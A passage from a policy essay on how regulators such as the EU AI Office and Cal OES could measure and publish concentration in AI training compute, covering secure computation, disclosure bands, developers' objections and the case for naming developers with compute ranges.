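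A university or other research centre could run a secure computation without ever seeing a developer's figure. *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) notes that this reduces the number of people with full access to the data, and with it the liability for a leak. But the centre couldn't compel developers to take part, and one large developer's refusal would ruin the result. The centre also couldn't easily check the figures they submitted. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes this conflict between keeping information private and letting its recipient verify it.

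The AI Office seems the best place to start for a measure based on training compute, because it can already request the data. It could ask Eurostat's statisticians to design the disclosure test without showing them the filings. A statistical office would be better suited to survey all the chips that developers use, since the AI Office would find it harder to justify the questions.

Secure computation is most useful when no single body may see everything. For a figure covering both the EU and California, developers could send masked numbers to the AI Office and the random numbers used to mask them to Cal OES. Cal OES would give the AI Office only the sum of the random numbers, as the third party does in Boston. Neither regulator could work out a developer's figure unless the two pooled their data. Lawyers might argue over whether a masked number counts as confidential information, so both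 laws should probably authorise the arrangement explicitly.

### The developers' case against publication

A developer could reasonably object that even a safe band becomes less safe over time. Each new band adds another constraint on the confidential figures, competitors keep learning from other sources, and a regulator that publishes one statistic will face pressure to publish more. The regulator could respond by committing to one measure a year, with fixed boundaries, and by repeating the disclosure test before each release, using all past releases and current public estimates. It should also be prepared to stop publishing if the test fails.

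Developers may also fear that people will misuse the figure. A high HHI for training compute doesn't prove that anyone has raised prices or abused their power. Six companies will look concentrated by the standards of most industries, so the regulator can publish the lowest possible HHI for six companies next to the actual band. Withholding the band wouldn't prevent bad arguments about concentration, because people already make them from rougher estimates.

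One security risk is that a foreign government might use a developer's chip count to decide which company to spy on. But an industry-wide band doesn't show who has the chips, and foreign governments can already read Epoch AI's list of names.

### The case for naming the developers

Some people would drop the aggregate statistics and make each large developer publish its compute. Anyone could then calculate the HHI, check the figures against power use and chip sales, and see which company had the most. An anonymous HHI can't show whether the leader has changed. If A and B swapped shares, the leader would change but the HHI would stay at 2,602.

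Banks show that this can work, and public estimates already name AI developers. An official figure might help a company that outsiders have overestimated.

The main objection to publishing named figures is that a developer's exact compute can be a trade secret, and an aggregate might answer the public's question with less commercial harm. Competitors would learn from a named figure how much a company could spend on its next model, and a company with an unexpected lead would lose the advantage of surprise. Many people would welcome the exposure of hidden leads, which are one of their main worries about concentrated power. Legislators could reasonably decide that this exposure justifies some commercial harm, but they should make that decision openly instead of leaving a regulator to infer it from a confidentiality clause.

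As a compromise, regulators could publish a range for each named developer, with an upper limit twice the lower one. Epoch AI's ranges for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are wider than that, so official ranges would add useful information about all three. Its ranges for OpenAI and SpaceXAI are narrower, so official ranges for those two would usually add less. The EU already requires providers to publish much wider ranges for their training data, so publishing named ranges for compute would be a smaller legal step than publishing exact figures.
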